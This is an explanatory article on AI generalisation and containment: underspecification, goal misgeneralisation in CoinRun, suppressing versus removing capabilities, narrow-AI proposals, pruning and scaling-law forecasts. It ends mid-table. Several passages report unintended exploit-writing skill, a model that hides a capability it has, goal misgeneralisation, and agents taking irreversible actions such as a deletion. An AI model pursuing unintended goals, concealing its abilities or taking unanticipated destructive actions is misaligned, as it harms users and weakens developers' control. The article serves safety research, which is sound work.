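# Controlling how AI systems generalise and containing capabilities beyond their intended scope

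## What it means for a model to go beyond its intended scope

The intended scope of an AI model is the set of tasks and conditions for which its developer intends it. A firm may want an assistant that only answers questions about bills, or one that repairs software but cannot attack it. Keeping a model within its scope is hard because developers don't specify its behaviour line by line. They train it on examples, and it generalises by applying what it learned to inputs that the examples did not include. Developers control this generalisation only indirectly, through the examples, so a model can end up with abilities or habits that nobody asked for.

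### How developers train a model

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Its training begins with pretraining, in which the network repeatedly predicts the next word or word fragment in a huge body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each batch to improve the predictions. A number called the loss measures how wrong the predictions are. Developers also compute the loss on text they held back from training (the test loss) to check that the model hasn't only memorised the training text.

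Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of examples chosen for a particular purpose, such as conversations in which an assistant answers helpfully. It can change every weight in the network, or developers can freeze the main model and train an adapter, a small set of added, removable weights, usually of a kind called LoRA. Reinforcement learning uses scores instead of example answers. The network makes an attempt, a person or program rates it, and training makes highly rated attempts more likely. Frontier systems go through several of these stages in a row, and Brown and Young (2026) point out in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* that some stages are meant specifically to shape the values the system will act on.

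Developers instil limits in a model the same way they give it capabilities, by training it. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, observes that every alignment technique in practical use is an ordinary training technique with different data. Training a model to predict the next word of internet text gives it capabilities, and training it the same way on examples of harmless conduct is safety training.

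Developers train a model on one range of inputs, and people then use it on another. The gap between the two is called distribution shift, and inputs that differ in kind from the training data are called out-of-distribution. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) write in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* that the gap is unavoidable for frontier models because the later training stages use a curated suite of tasks. Ordinary test sets don't measure the effect of the gap, since developers usually draw them from the same source as the training data.

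### Why the training data leave behaviour elsewhere open

Suppose a system must decide whether to answer a customer's message based on four yes-or-no facts: whether the message is about billing, whether the customer is logged in, whether the message is in English, and whether it is a weekday. These facts make 16 possible cases. The training data cover 12 of them and happen to leave out the four in which a customer who is not logged in asks about billing. Each row below stands for four cases, because language and weekday can vary freely.

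| Billing question | Logged in | Training data | Rule 1: answer all billing questions | Rule 2: answer billing questions from logged-in customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Decline | Decline | Decline |
| No | Yes | Decline | Decline | Decline |
| Yes | Yes | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| Yes | No | No examples | Answer | Decline |

Both rules fit the training data perfectly, but they give opposite results on all four missing cases. Each missing case can go either way, so 2^4 = 16 different rules fit the 12 examples, including odd ones under which the model answers logged-out customers only on weekdays. For any missing case, the model would answer under eight of the rules and decline under the other eight. More training on the same 12 examples would not rule out any of the 16 rules.

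Which rule the system learns depends on its inductive bias, the built-in tendency of the network and training algorithm to favour some rules over others that fit the data equally well. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied a larger version of this puzzle, with seven binary inputs and so 128 cases. They trained networks on 64 cases and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 rules fit the training half, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance on the test half. Neural networks do much better when the true rule is simple, because they are strongly biased towards simple rules. The probability that a network with random weights expresses a given rule falls roughly exponentially with the rule's complexity. When Mingard and colleagues weakened this bias by changing how they set the initial weights,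 the networks still fitted the training cases but did significantly worse on the simpler targets.

So a preference for simplicity explains why networks generalise at all, but it doesn't guarantee that they learn the rule the developer had in mind. In the billing example, Rule 1 is simpler, and a developer who wanted Rule 2 would find out only when someone who was not logged in asked about a bill.

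### Equal test loss, different behaviour

Language models have the same problem because of how their training loss is defined. If the training text contains sequence $x$ with probability $p(x)$ and the model assigns it probability $q(x)$, the expected loss is $-\sum_x p(x)\log q(x)$. A sequence with $p(x)=0$ contributes nothing to the sum. When a user types a prompt that could never occur in training, the model still produces some continuation, but the loss is the same whatever that continuation is. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call this non-identifiability, because even unlimited data from the same source would not single out one model.

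Researchers tested a model trained on a toy language whose sentences consist of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Two rules describe the language: the counts match, and no a ever follows a b. The researchers gave the model openings such as "abaa", which already break the ordering rule, and it still made the counts match in 43.7% of cases. Two other models had received extra training data, meant to improve this skill in one and undermine it in the other. They reached the same test loss but scored very differently on the skill.

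The spread can be just as large in natural language. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the usual test. But when the subject and object were swapped, as in judging whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor", scores ranged from 0% to 66.2%. The runs agreed reasonably well on five of the six categories of trick sentences. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documented the same pattern in medical imaging, clinical risk prediction and other fields, and called it underspecification.

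Chance in pretraining also affects how a model generalises after fine-tuning. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small networks on statements about the distances and directions between cities, changing only the random seed (which sets the starting weights and the order of the data). Their final losses were within 5% of one another. Yang and Park then fine-tuned every network on a new task, computing angles, with cities that were either all from the Americas or all from the rest of the world, and tested it on mixtures of the two. Accuracy on the mixtures ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Picking the network with the lowest loss would hardly have helped, since only two of the 27 networks with the lowest loss were among the 15 that generalised well.

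The difference between good and bad networks was their internal map of the cities. Copying the internal activations of one of the best networks into two poor ones raised their accuracy from the floor to 0.28 and 0.27. Training a poor network to imitate the good one's outputs made their outputs more similar, but the poor network's generalisation stayed at the floor. Two networks can therefore produce nearly the same outputs in testing and still respond differently to further training.

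These are small networks on an artificial task, and some evidence suggests more stability across seeds. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) reports 45 new pretraining runs of language models with up to 410 million weights, in which training was highly consistent across seeds, with a few outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that predictions from different seeds become more similar again late in training for larger models, but never do for smaller ones. Larger scale may well reduce the differences between seeds. But the same paper found the weakest agreement on rare words and content words, as one would expect if the models differ most where training data are scarce.

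### Capability and disposition

A model can go beyond its intended scope in its capabilities or in its dispositions. A capability is a type of task that the model can perform if someone prompts or trains it to, and a disposition is what the model tends to do.

Models sometimes develop capabilities their developers did not intend. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from 2026, is a prominent example. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's skill at writing exploits (working attacks on software flaws) as a step-change over earlier models. The model could find complex flaws and chain them into complete attacks, which was one of the main reasons Anthropic restricted its rollout instead of releasing it generally. Anthropic had not explicitly trained it to do this, and says the skill followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning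 and autonomy. Such a capability is a problem even if the model never attacks anything unprompted, because a user may ask it to.

In other cases the capability carries over to new conditions as intended, but the goal does not. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then moved the coin. The agent still jumped over obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. Like the two billing rules above, "go right" and "get the coin" had earned identical rewards throughout training.

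Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent still acts capably in a new environment but earns little reward and appears to pursue a different objective. To separate this from incompetence, they compare the probability of the agent's path assuming it is pursuing some goal with the probability assuming it is following an arbitrary policy. The test distinguished the two in a small grid world, giving a 99.99% probability of goal-directedness to an agent that went to the wrong place and under 7% to one that got stuck. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in complex environments.

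Raw scores can hide the failure. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. An agent that ignores the coin will often bump into it on the way. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, examined such an agent and found signs that its internal state does not represent the coin at all.

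In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for agents to find them anywhere. Both fixes require developers to know which two goals the training data failed to distinguish, which is much harder for a general assistant than for a game with one coin.

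Behaviour outside the training range still follows patterns. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to seek objects of a given shape and colour in mazes, some of them with a second goal after the first, and then offered them pairs of objects in 276 new environments. Giving each object a single score was enough to predict which of two an agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Agents trained on a second goal kept preferences from the first stage of training. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Yet when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the yellow gem 89% of the time. Both teams trained agents on screen images with the same algorithm, so a preference for shape or colour may not carry over even between similar set-ups.

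Researchers disagree about how far this applies to language models. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) found only one weak positive result for goal misgeneralisation in such systems, which may just have been inconsistent behaviour, and judged the concept poorly defined. "Disposition" is a safer word because it doesn't imply that the network contains a goal. It also covers emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behaviour that can appear after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

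Language models can clearly have a capability without being disposed to use it. Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately demonstrated this by fine-tuning a small model on an equal mixture of two policies. One policy answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and the other did the reverse. The questions under the two labels were identical. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to label A only. Accuracy under label A rose from 40% to 63%. Under label B, it fell from 40% to zero because the model now refused to answer.

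Their explanation is that the model behaves like a weighted mixture of policies, $\pi_w(y|x)=\sum_i w_i\,\pi_i(y|x)$, where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the response. Reinforcement learning raises the weight $w_i$ of whichever policy scores best on the training tasks, which also makes that policy's other behaviours more likely. They acknowledge that the set-up is artificial, but it still proves that a model can score zero on a test of something it is able to do.

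### Why developers cannot switch generalisation off

Removing generalisation would not solve the problem, because a model that did not generalise would be a lookup table. It would have no answer for the four missing cases in the billing example, or for nearly any message in real use. *Understanding and Controlling LLM Generalization*, a research agenda, starts from the premise that nobody will ever be able to train a model on all the contexts it meets in deployment. Removing the network's preferences among rules doesn't help either, because that yields the random learner of Mingard and colleagues, which performs at chance.

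Wanted and unwanted capabilities also overlap. A model that can find a flaw in a program in order to repair it has most of what it needs to exploit the flaw. Developers therefore want only some of what a model learns to carry over to new situations, and they try to control this mainly through their choice of training data. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that this control is indirect, because data shape the structures that form inside the network and those structures determine behaviour in new situations. It adds that researchers understand neither step well. Barzdukas and colleagues describe the science of generalisation for frontier systems as "still in its infancy".

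For that reason, developers also use containment, which means limiting what a model can learn, will do or can reach. These limits are supposed to hold even when the model generalises in a way nobody foresaw. For example, a billing assistant with no access to the accounts of logged-out customers cannot disclose them, whichever of the 16 rules it has learned.

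## Setting the scope: a narrow system or a restricted general one

Testers can check whether a model stays within its intended scope only if the developer has defined that scope precisely enough for a test to show a violation. "Helps with code, avoids hacking" is too vague, because it doesn't settle whether a model passes if it refuses to write an attack but would write one after an afternoon of fine-tuning. *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between suppressing a capability, so that the model still has it but does not normally show it, and removing it, so that nobody can bring it out. Many existing methods only suppress capabilities.

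### Four statuses for a task

A testable scope lists tasks and gives each one a status. Four statuses cover most cases.

| Status | What the developer commits to | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The model does the task on an ordinary request | The model fails or declines |
| Present but refused | The model could do the task, but it declines or a filter blocks the answer | A user obtains the result by rewording the request |
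| Absent from the weights | The model cannot do the task, even after a stated amount of fine-tuning | Fine-tuning within that amount brings the ability out |
| Present without the tools | The model may know how to do the task, but the system gives it no means of acting | An action reaches something outside the permitted environment |

The right way to restrict a capability depends on who will have access to the model. Refusal may be enough when users can only send messages to a company's servers. It is much weaker for an open-weight model, which anyone can download, because users can switch off any filters and fine-tune the refusals away. Withholding tools has the same weakness, since users can connect the downloaded model to other software.

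A developer can promise that a model lacks a capability only against a stated amount of effort to restore it. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) test whether a capability is absent by fine-tuning the model on 512 sequences of the unwanted material, about half a million tokens (words or word fragments). They expect that someone with far more data or computing power could partly restore a capability even in a model that never saw the relevant texts.

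The scope must also cover more than the model's weights. The position paper *Comprehensive AI Governance Requires Addressing Non-Model Capability Gains* argues that capabilities increasingly come from outside the base model, for instance from extra computation while answering or from scaffolds (software that lets a model plan, call tools and try again). A coding model with one attempt and no internet access may fail at a task that it could complete with a thousand attempts and a debugger. The developer should state which set-up the scope applies to.

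Different users may need different scopes. Under the computer security principle of least privilege, each request gets only the access it needs. *No More, No Less* (2026) observes that deployed language models almost never follow this principle, because one access point serves every user and every request. It proposes limits inside the model. A monitor collects signals about the request, an allocator decides how much access to grant, and an enforcer restricts how much of the network's internal computation the request can reach.

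### The capability profile

Roland and colleagues give a formal version of the part of a scope that concerns the weights. They divide the training data into datasets $D_1, \dots, D_N$. The core dataset $D_1$ holds general material, and each of the others teaches one additional capability. A capability profile $S$ is the list of capabilities that a given version of the model should have, written as a subset of $\{1,\dots,N\}$ that always includes 1. Two further sets follow from it:

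$$R = S \setminus \{1\}, \qquad F = \{2,\dots,N\} \setminus S.$$

The retain set $R$ contains the additional capabilities to keep, and the forget set $F$ contains those the model should lack. The model for profile $S$ should have a low loss on held-out data for everything in $S$ and a high loss on everything in $F$. Each of the $N-1$ additional capabilities can be kept or excluded, so there are $2^{N-1}$ possible profiles.

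A raw loss figure is hard to interpret, because some kinds of text are harder to predict than others. Roland and colleagues therefore convert it into a compute ratio. They train a baseline model on all the data and fit a curve $L_i(s)$ that gives its loss on dataset $D_i$ at training step $s$. Reading the curve backwards gives the step at which the baseline had reached any particular loss. If $\ell(M, D_i)$ is the loss of model $M$ on $D_i$, and $M_{BL}$ is the finished baseline, then

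$$CR(M, D_i) = \frac{L_i^{-1}(\ell(M, D_i))}{L_i^{-1}(\ell(M_{BL}, D_i))}.$$

A ratio of 0.2 means the model predicts this material as well as the baseline did a fifth of the way through training. Ideally the ratio would be at least 1 for everything in $S$ and 0 for everything in $F$.

A compute ratio of zero is not a realistic target, though. In one experiment, a small model trained on children's stories, but none about deadlines, still had a compute ratio of 0.65 on the deadline stories, presumably because most of what helps to predict one children's story helps with any other. It is fairer to compare the system with a model trained without the forget data. The scope also needs to be tested on complete tasks, because a model that scores low on predicting texts about a subject may still be able to do the work.

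### Example: a coding assistant that repairs but does not attack

Suppose a company wants an assistant that writes and repairs software but does not develop exploits. It might sort six tasks as follows.

| Task | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Write a function from a description | Present | This is the product's main purpose |
| Find and repair a security flaw in the user's own code | Present | Users need secure software |
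| Write an input that crashes the user's program, to check a repair | Present | Without it, nobody knows whether the repair worked |
| Write a program that copies saved passwords and sends them to a stranger | Present but refused | It needs only ordinary programming skills |
| Turn a flaw into a working exploit | Absent from the weights | The harm is severe and most users have no need for it |
| Change or delete data on a live server | Present without the tools | The commands are routine, but a mistake may be irreversible |

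To write the profile, let $D_1$ be general text and ordinary code, $D_2$ examples of security flaws and their fixes, and $D_3$ working exploits and explanations of how people built them. The company wants $S=\{1,2\}$, so $R=\{2\}$ and $F=\{3\}$. It could offer a vetted security team a second version with $S=\{1,2,3\}$.

Only one of the six tasks belongs to the forget set. The password thief and the live server require abilities that the assistant needs for its proper work, so the company cannot deal with them by removing training data and has to rely on refusals and the permissions of the surrounding system. Permissions matter even when nobody intends harm. In a consensus report on safety research priorities from a meeting in Singapore, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) mention early incidents in which AI agents took irreversible actions that their users had not anticipated, including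 a deletion at a software company in July 2025.

### Where the categories blur

The hardest line to draw in this example is between a crashing input and an exploit. To check a repair, an engineer looks for an input that crashes the old version of the program but not the new one. An attacker starts with the same input, then works out how to make the flaw run commands of their choice. A more cautious company could put crashing inputs out of scope too, but its assistant would then hand over repairs it had not checked.

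Even to repair a missing length check, the assistant has to understand how overlong data can overwrite neighbouring memory, which is what an attacker exploits. Claude Mythos Preview's unplanned skill at exploits suggests that leaving out $D_3$ might not be enough. In describing work on model modules that developers can switch off, Anthropic acknowledges that some dual-use capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly. Roland and colleagues did separate cybersecurity from general material in their experiments, but their cybersecurity data consisted of research papers, and telling those apart from everything else requires a much coarser distinction than the one between repairing a flaw and exploiting it.

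Harmless skills can also combine into a harmful one. The password thief has to find the folder where a browser keeps its data, read a file and send its contents over the internet. A user could ask for each piece in a separate conversation, and each request would be in scope. Bengio and colleagues give this splitting of harmful tasks into harmless parts as one reason boundaries are hard to define. The model may also combine the pieces itself. Siddiqui and colleagues warn that a model stripped of specific harmful knowledge might work it out again from the remaining basic concepts. They consider controls on the whole system better suited to this problem than changes to the training data.

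A written scope is still useful, but it should say whether obtaining an exploit in pieces counts as a failure, and the company's testers should try to obtain one that way. The company should also decide in advance how much repair skill it would give up to remove exploit development. If removal would sacrifice more than that, exploit development moves to "present but refused", and the company has to judge the release assuming the model still has the ability.

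### Proposals for narrower systems

The example so far has involved a general model with some abilities removed. Several researchers have proposed building more limited systems from the start, though they differ on what to limit.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that very advanced AI need not take the form of a single agent pursuing its own goals. He proposes comprehensive AI services (CAIS), in which AI systems would perform particular tasks, such as translation or engineering design, and some would develop new services. Together, these systems could become as capable as a general intelligence without any one of them being a general agent. In a talk that Effective Altruism (2018) published, Drexler explained that "comprehensive" in CAIS plays the role that "general" plays in artificial general intelligence (AGI). CAIS still includes agents, but as products for particular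 purposes.

Drexler's main example is translation. A translation system turns one text into another and then stops. It might translate better if it knew a lot about psychology, history and chemistry, and training it for quality and efficiency would direct all that knowledge to translating. Drexler concludes that a system can have a narrow task and very broad knowledge. He also separates development from use, so that the translator has no mechanism for changing itself and its developers can test a stable product before release.

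For the coding assistant, this would reduce the risks of autonomy more than the risks of misuse. A service that repairs one program and then stops is less likely to do something unexpected to a live server. But if it has broad knowledge of software, it probably also knows how to attack software, and a user can ask it to help with that. Drexler includes empowering bad actors among the risks of AI services. Since 2019, developers have also come to use a single general language model to translate, summarise and write code, then give it a narrow role through prompts and fine-tuning.

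Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* separates three properties that people often run together. Autonomy is the ability to act independently, generality is breadth of scope, and intelligence is competence at a task. Aguirre describes AGI as a system that is high in all three. Tool AI, by contrast, is AI that people can control and use, and that does not become their rival or replacement. Bengio and colleagues adopt the scheme and give examples:

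| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Low | Low | High |
| A robotic lawn mower | High | Low | Low |
| A future self-driving car better than any human driver | High | Low | High |

They consider AlphaFold and the lawn mower easy to control, and they think the car would pose a negligible risk of escaping human control because it could only drive. They say developers can limit autonomy by confining an agent to a closed environment (a sandbox), generality by removing knowledge of dangerous fields, and intelligence by using a system no more capable than the job requires. The scheme mainly addresses loss of control. A program that only wrote excellent exploits on request would have low autonomy and low generality, like AlphaFold, but would still be dangerous if someone malicious used it.

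Yoshua Bengio, working with another group, made a separate proposal in 2025 called Scientist AI, which would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for observed data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with an explicit measure of uncertainty in both. It could help with research, or estimate whether an AI agent's proposed action would cause harm and block it if the probability were too high. Scientist AI would be very general and very intelligent, so its safety depends on keeping it from having goals or acting on them. A trustworthy answer to "how could someone exploit this program?" would still be useful to an attacker, so the coding company would also need to limit the questions it answers.

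Another position paper, *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), argues that developers should prioritise limits on what a system can control and know over limits on its intelligence. One objection is that the paper's own model shows large delays in progress whenever intelligence is lower, so intelligence might be the better thing to limit. The paper replies that if AI advances slowly enough for anyone to limit intelligence, then limits on control and knowledge also have time to work, and that less intelligent models are less useful. Another objection is that a sufficiently intelligent system could work out the missing knowledge by reasoning. The paper answers that ideas become knowledge only after confirmation, as with the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in 1964 and detected in 2012. That reply is much weaker for software,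 because an assistant with a sandbox can run a candidate exploit and see within seconds whether it works.

### Can developers train a strong narrow model?

These proposals leave open whether a model can be excellent at one thing without learning much else. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) investigates two obstacles: some skills may depend on broader training, and a network may not store its skills in separate places.

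For the first, they designed an artificial task in which a network receives a string of 64 ones and zeros, plus four switches. Each switch stands for a different group of four positions in the string. When one switch is on, the network must compute whether the number of ones in that group is odd or even. When all four are on, it must do the same for all 16 positions together. The combined task is hard to learn directly but easy for a network that can already do the four simple ones, since it only needs to combine four results.

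Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the four simple tasks and the combined task, and 27 of them learned the combined task within 2 billion examples. Those 27 typically needed no more than 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained on the combined task alone learned it within the 2 billion limit. All these networks had two hidden layers (layers of artificial neurons between input and output). With one hidden layer, 19 of 40 networks learned the combined task from the mixture, and they learned it more slowly. This fits the idea that one layer solves the simple tasks and the next combines them.

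The researchers call the task fairly contrived. Many real skills do not depend on broad training, and the researchers point out that self-driving cars do not need to learn from a large body of text. Still, the experiment shows that leaving everything else out of the training data can make a narrow skill harder to acquire. A company that trained its assistant only on repair examples might run into this problem, because repair probably builds on simpler skills such as following what a program does.

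A developer could instead train a broad model and cut it down by pruning, which means deleting parts of the network. Michaud and colleagues score each part $g$ by how much the loss on the wanted task changes without it:

$$s_g = \left|\,\mathbb{E}\left[L(f(x;\theta),y) - L(f(x;\theta_g^*),y)\right]\right|,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\theta_g^*$ for the weights after deleting $g$. They delete the parts with the lowest scores first, then train briefly on the wanted task to repair the damage.

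They tested pruning on networks that had learned two unrelated combined tasks, trying to keep one and remove the other. They pruned as far as they could while still being able to restore 98% accuracy on the wanted task. In many networks, a little extra training also brought back some of the unwanted skill, while in others that skill was permanently removed. The outcome depended heavily on the random seed, so the same procedure may remove a skill from one network and leave it recoverable in another.

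An additional training step worked better. The researchers continued training on the wanted task and added a penalty,

$$\lambda \sum_{g} \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} \theta_i^2},$$

which pushes the weights of entire neurons towards zero unless the task needs them. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. After 10,000 steps of this they could prune more neurons, and they could not recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning. This is encouraging, but the two skills in these small networks had no logical connection. Repairing and exploiting a flaw do.

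The next experiment used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, and the narrow task was to classify only the even digits. Michaud and colleagues started with a general network that had two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons each and classified 98.7% of test images correctly. They compared two ways of pruning it with training a small network from scratch and with distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one. Every method had to reach 97% accuracy, and they averaged each result over 10 runs. Both forms of pruning gave better combinations of network size and training data than the alternatives. Aggressive pruning could produce networks with fewer than 25 hidden neurons that reached 97%, which the other methods could not do consistently.

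In the language-model experiment, the narrow task was Python code. The researchers pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion weights, by removing 50% to 95% of certain neurons and 50% to 90% of the channels that carry information between layers. They then trained the remainder on Python documents. For comparison, they trained models of nine sizes from scratch and distilled others from the larger Llama-3.1-8B. For a given model size and amount of data, pruning did substantially better than both. The researchers describe this finding as tentative because they did not tune the training settings for each model size.

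Deleting the lowest-scoring parts did less damage at first than deleting random ones, but further training closed the gap. In one comparison, the model pruned by score returned to the original model's loss of about 1.3 after 5,365 steps, when the randomly pruned model's loss was 1.301. Michaud and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has no distinct set of "Python" neurons. The scores may be part of the explanation, because they were quick estimates in this experiment. For neurons, they correlated well with the measured effect of deletion (0.80 on a logarithmic scale), but for the channels between layers they barely correlated (0.05).

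Neither the MNIST nor the Llama experiment tested the pruned models outside the narrow task, which is the most important gap for someone writing a scope. The results show that pruning is an efficient way to make a small specialised model, but not that the model has lost its other abilities. A Python model might well keep some skill at exploits in any case, since people write exploits in Python too.

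Michaud and colleagues end by asking whether a general model's performance comes mostly from a large collection of separate skills or from a single general method of solving problems. If the skills are separate, developers should in principle be able to transfer the ones they want into a smaller system. If there is a single method, a narrow system of equal strength may be very hard to build.

### The economic objection

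Even if strong narrow systems are possible, companies may not want to build them. Michaud and colleagues observe that the best AI system in any given field today is usually a general one. A developer can also train a general system once and sell it for many purposes. Training a separate model on filtered data for each profile requires one training run per profile, so the five profiles that Roland and colleagues compared cost five times as much as a single model. Autonomy also has commercial value, because handing an entire project to an agent saves the time of employees who would otherwise choose each task for a narrow tool and check the result.

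Drexler replies that customers pay for services, and a broad enough set of services can supply whatever a general agent would. The ability to develop AI does not make a translation system more valuable, and keeping costs down favours systems that use computation only for their task. Bengio and colleagues add that people often use AI for simple questions, summaries and brainstorming, which do not need the most intelligent model available. A smaller system is cheaper and safer for these uses.

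The reply is convincing for the billing assistant but much less so for the coding assistant. Customers with difficult bugs will want the model that repairs them best, which is likely to be a general one. Restricting a general model keeps most of the commercial advantage, because the expensive pretraining serves every customer, and the modules that Roland and colleagues propose would let one training run support many profiles. The company in the example would therefore probably start with a general model and try to keep exploit development out of it. As the model gets better at repair, the company would also have to check whether the model is getting better at exploits.

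## Forecasting which capabilities will transfer

The company with the coding assistant needs to know whether its next model will be able to write exploits, ideally before it pays to train that model. It can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so it has to extrapolate from smaller models, older versions and checkpoints (copies of a network saved partway through training). These forecasts are fairly accurate for tasks that current models can already do some of the time. They are much less accurate for tasks that every current model fails, which may include the capabilities a developer most wants to keep out.

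### Extrapolating scores from scale

As developers add data, weights and computing power, pretraining loss falls along a smooth curve, so they can predict a large model's loss from a series of small ones. Researchers call such a curve a scaling law. The difficulty is getting from the loss to a score on a particular task. One common formula is

$$y = a\,e^{cx} + b,$$

where $y$ is the score, $x$ measures how badly the model predicts held-out text, and the constants $a$, $b$ and $c$ come from fitting the formula to small models.

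*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably with scale on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores fell, changed direction, jumped suddenly, were too noisy or showed no trend. The trend could also depend on the experimental set-up. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, followed a clean trend in one group's experiments but rose and fell in another's, although both groups had trained models on some of the same text. Lourie and colleagues think better techniques may eventually fix this, and they recommend that developers confirm the trend for each task before relying on it.

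*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports more optimistic results. It fits accuracy directly to the amount of training computation and finds that several popular benchmarks (standard tests) scale predictably. The two results are compatible if popular benchmarks scale more predictably than the average task, but a developer worried about an unusual capability can't assume that it will scale as predictably as a popular benchmark.

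The same three New York University researchers and two colleagues later got better forecasts without a fixed formula. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict a model's future accuracy from its accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. The mean error across 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a conventional scaling law, and the method also worked on model families that were not in its training data. It still needs a record of past accuracy, which is of little use if the model has so far performed no better than chance. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) reports errors of 0 to 1.5% on reasoning benchmarks, excluding one outlier, but in forecasting dangerous capabilities the outlier could be the case that matters.

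Another approach is to forecast the best score developers are likely to get from a given amount of pretraining. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) fitted a curve for each of six benchmarks to older open-weight models, so that 98% of fine-tuned models scored below it. They then checked each curve on the next period's releases. On four benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of 98%. On hard mathematics problems, new models scored above the curve more often than the expected 2%, because training methods kept improving.

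That two-point figure measures how many models beat the curve, not how far their scores were from it. Zhang and colleagues also checked the curve only at amounts of computation that the older models had covered. Their result is good evidence that a ceiling can hold while training methods change, but it doesn't test a forecast for a much larger model.

Forecast error also depends on the benchmark. *Signal and Noise* (2025), which covers 465 models and 30 benchmarks, finds that forecasts are worse for benchmarks whose scores fluctuate more from one checkpoint to the next. Averaging scores across several checkpoints improves the forecasts.

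### Using the correlation between benchmarks

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites an average correlation of 0.73 between twelve tests across 591 models. Squaring that gives about 0.53, so one test typically accounts for around half of the variation in another, and several tests together account for more.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which filled less than a quarter of the possible combinations. They found that two numbers per model explain most of the differences. If $s_{mb}$ is the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$, written as a fraction, their method rests on roughly this approximation:

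$$\log\frac{s_{mb}}{1-s_{mb}} \approx u_{m1}v_{b1} + u_{m2}v_{b2}.$$

The two $u$ values describe the model and the two $v$ values describe the benchmark. A few known scores are enough to estimate a new model's $u$ values, and the formula then predicts the model's other scores.

When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid some of the scores, the method predicted them with a median error of 4.6 points. They also tested it on 27 newly released models, using five scores from each model and otherwise only data from before its release. The median error was 4.83 points. The public scores are also inconsistent, since a different testing set-up can move a score by more than five points.

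This method only works on a model that developers can already test, so it can help predict capabilities they haven't measured but not those of a model that hasn't been trained. It also assumes that the new model resembles the old ones. If the coding company removes exploits from the training data, or another company gives its model thousands of hours of practice at them, the usual relationship between coding scores and exploit scores may not hold. A large gap between the predicted and measured exploit scores would then be a useful sign that something in training had affected that capability in particular.

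### Why some abilities seem to appear suddenly

In 2022, Wei and colleagues described what they called emergent abilities, where models perform a task at chance up to some scale and then improve abruptly. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. If a scoring rule gives no credit for a nearly correct answer, steady improvement can look like a sudden leap.

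This can happen when a task needs $n$ correct steps in a row. If the model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability $p^n$.

| Accuracy per step | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | Almost 0% |
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% |

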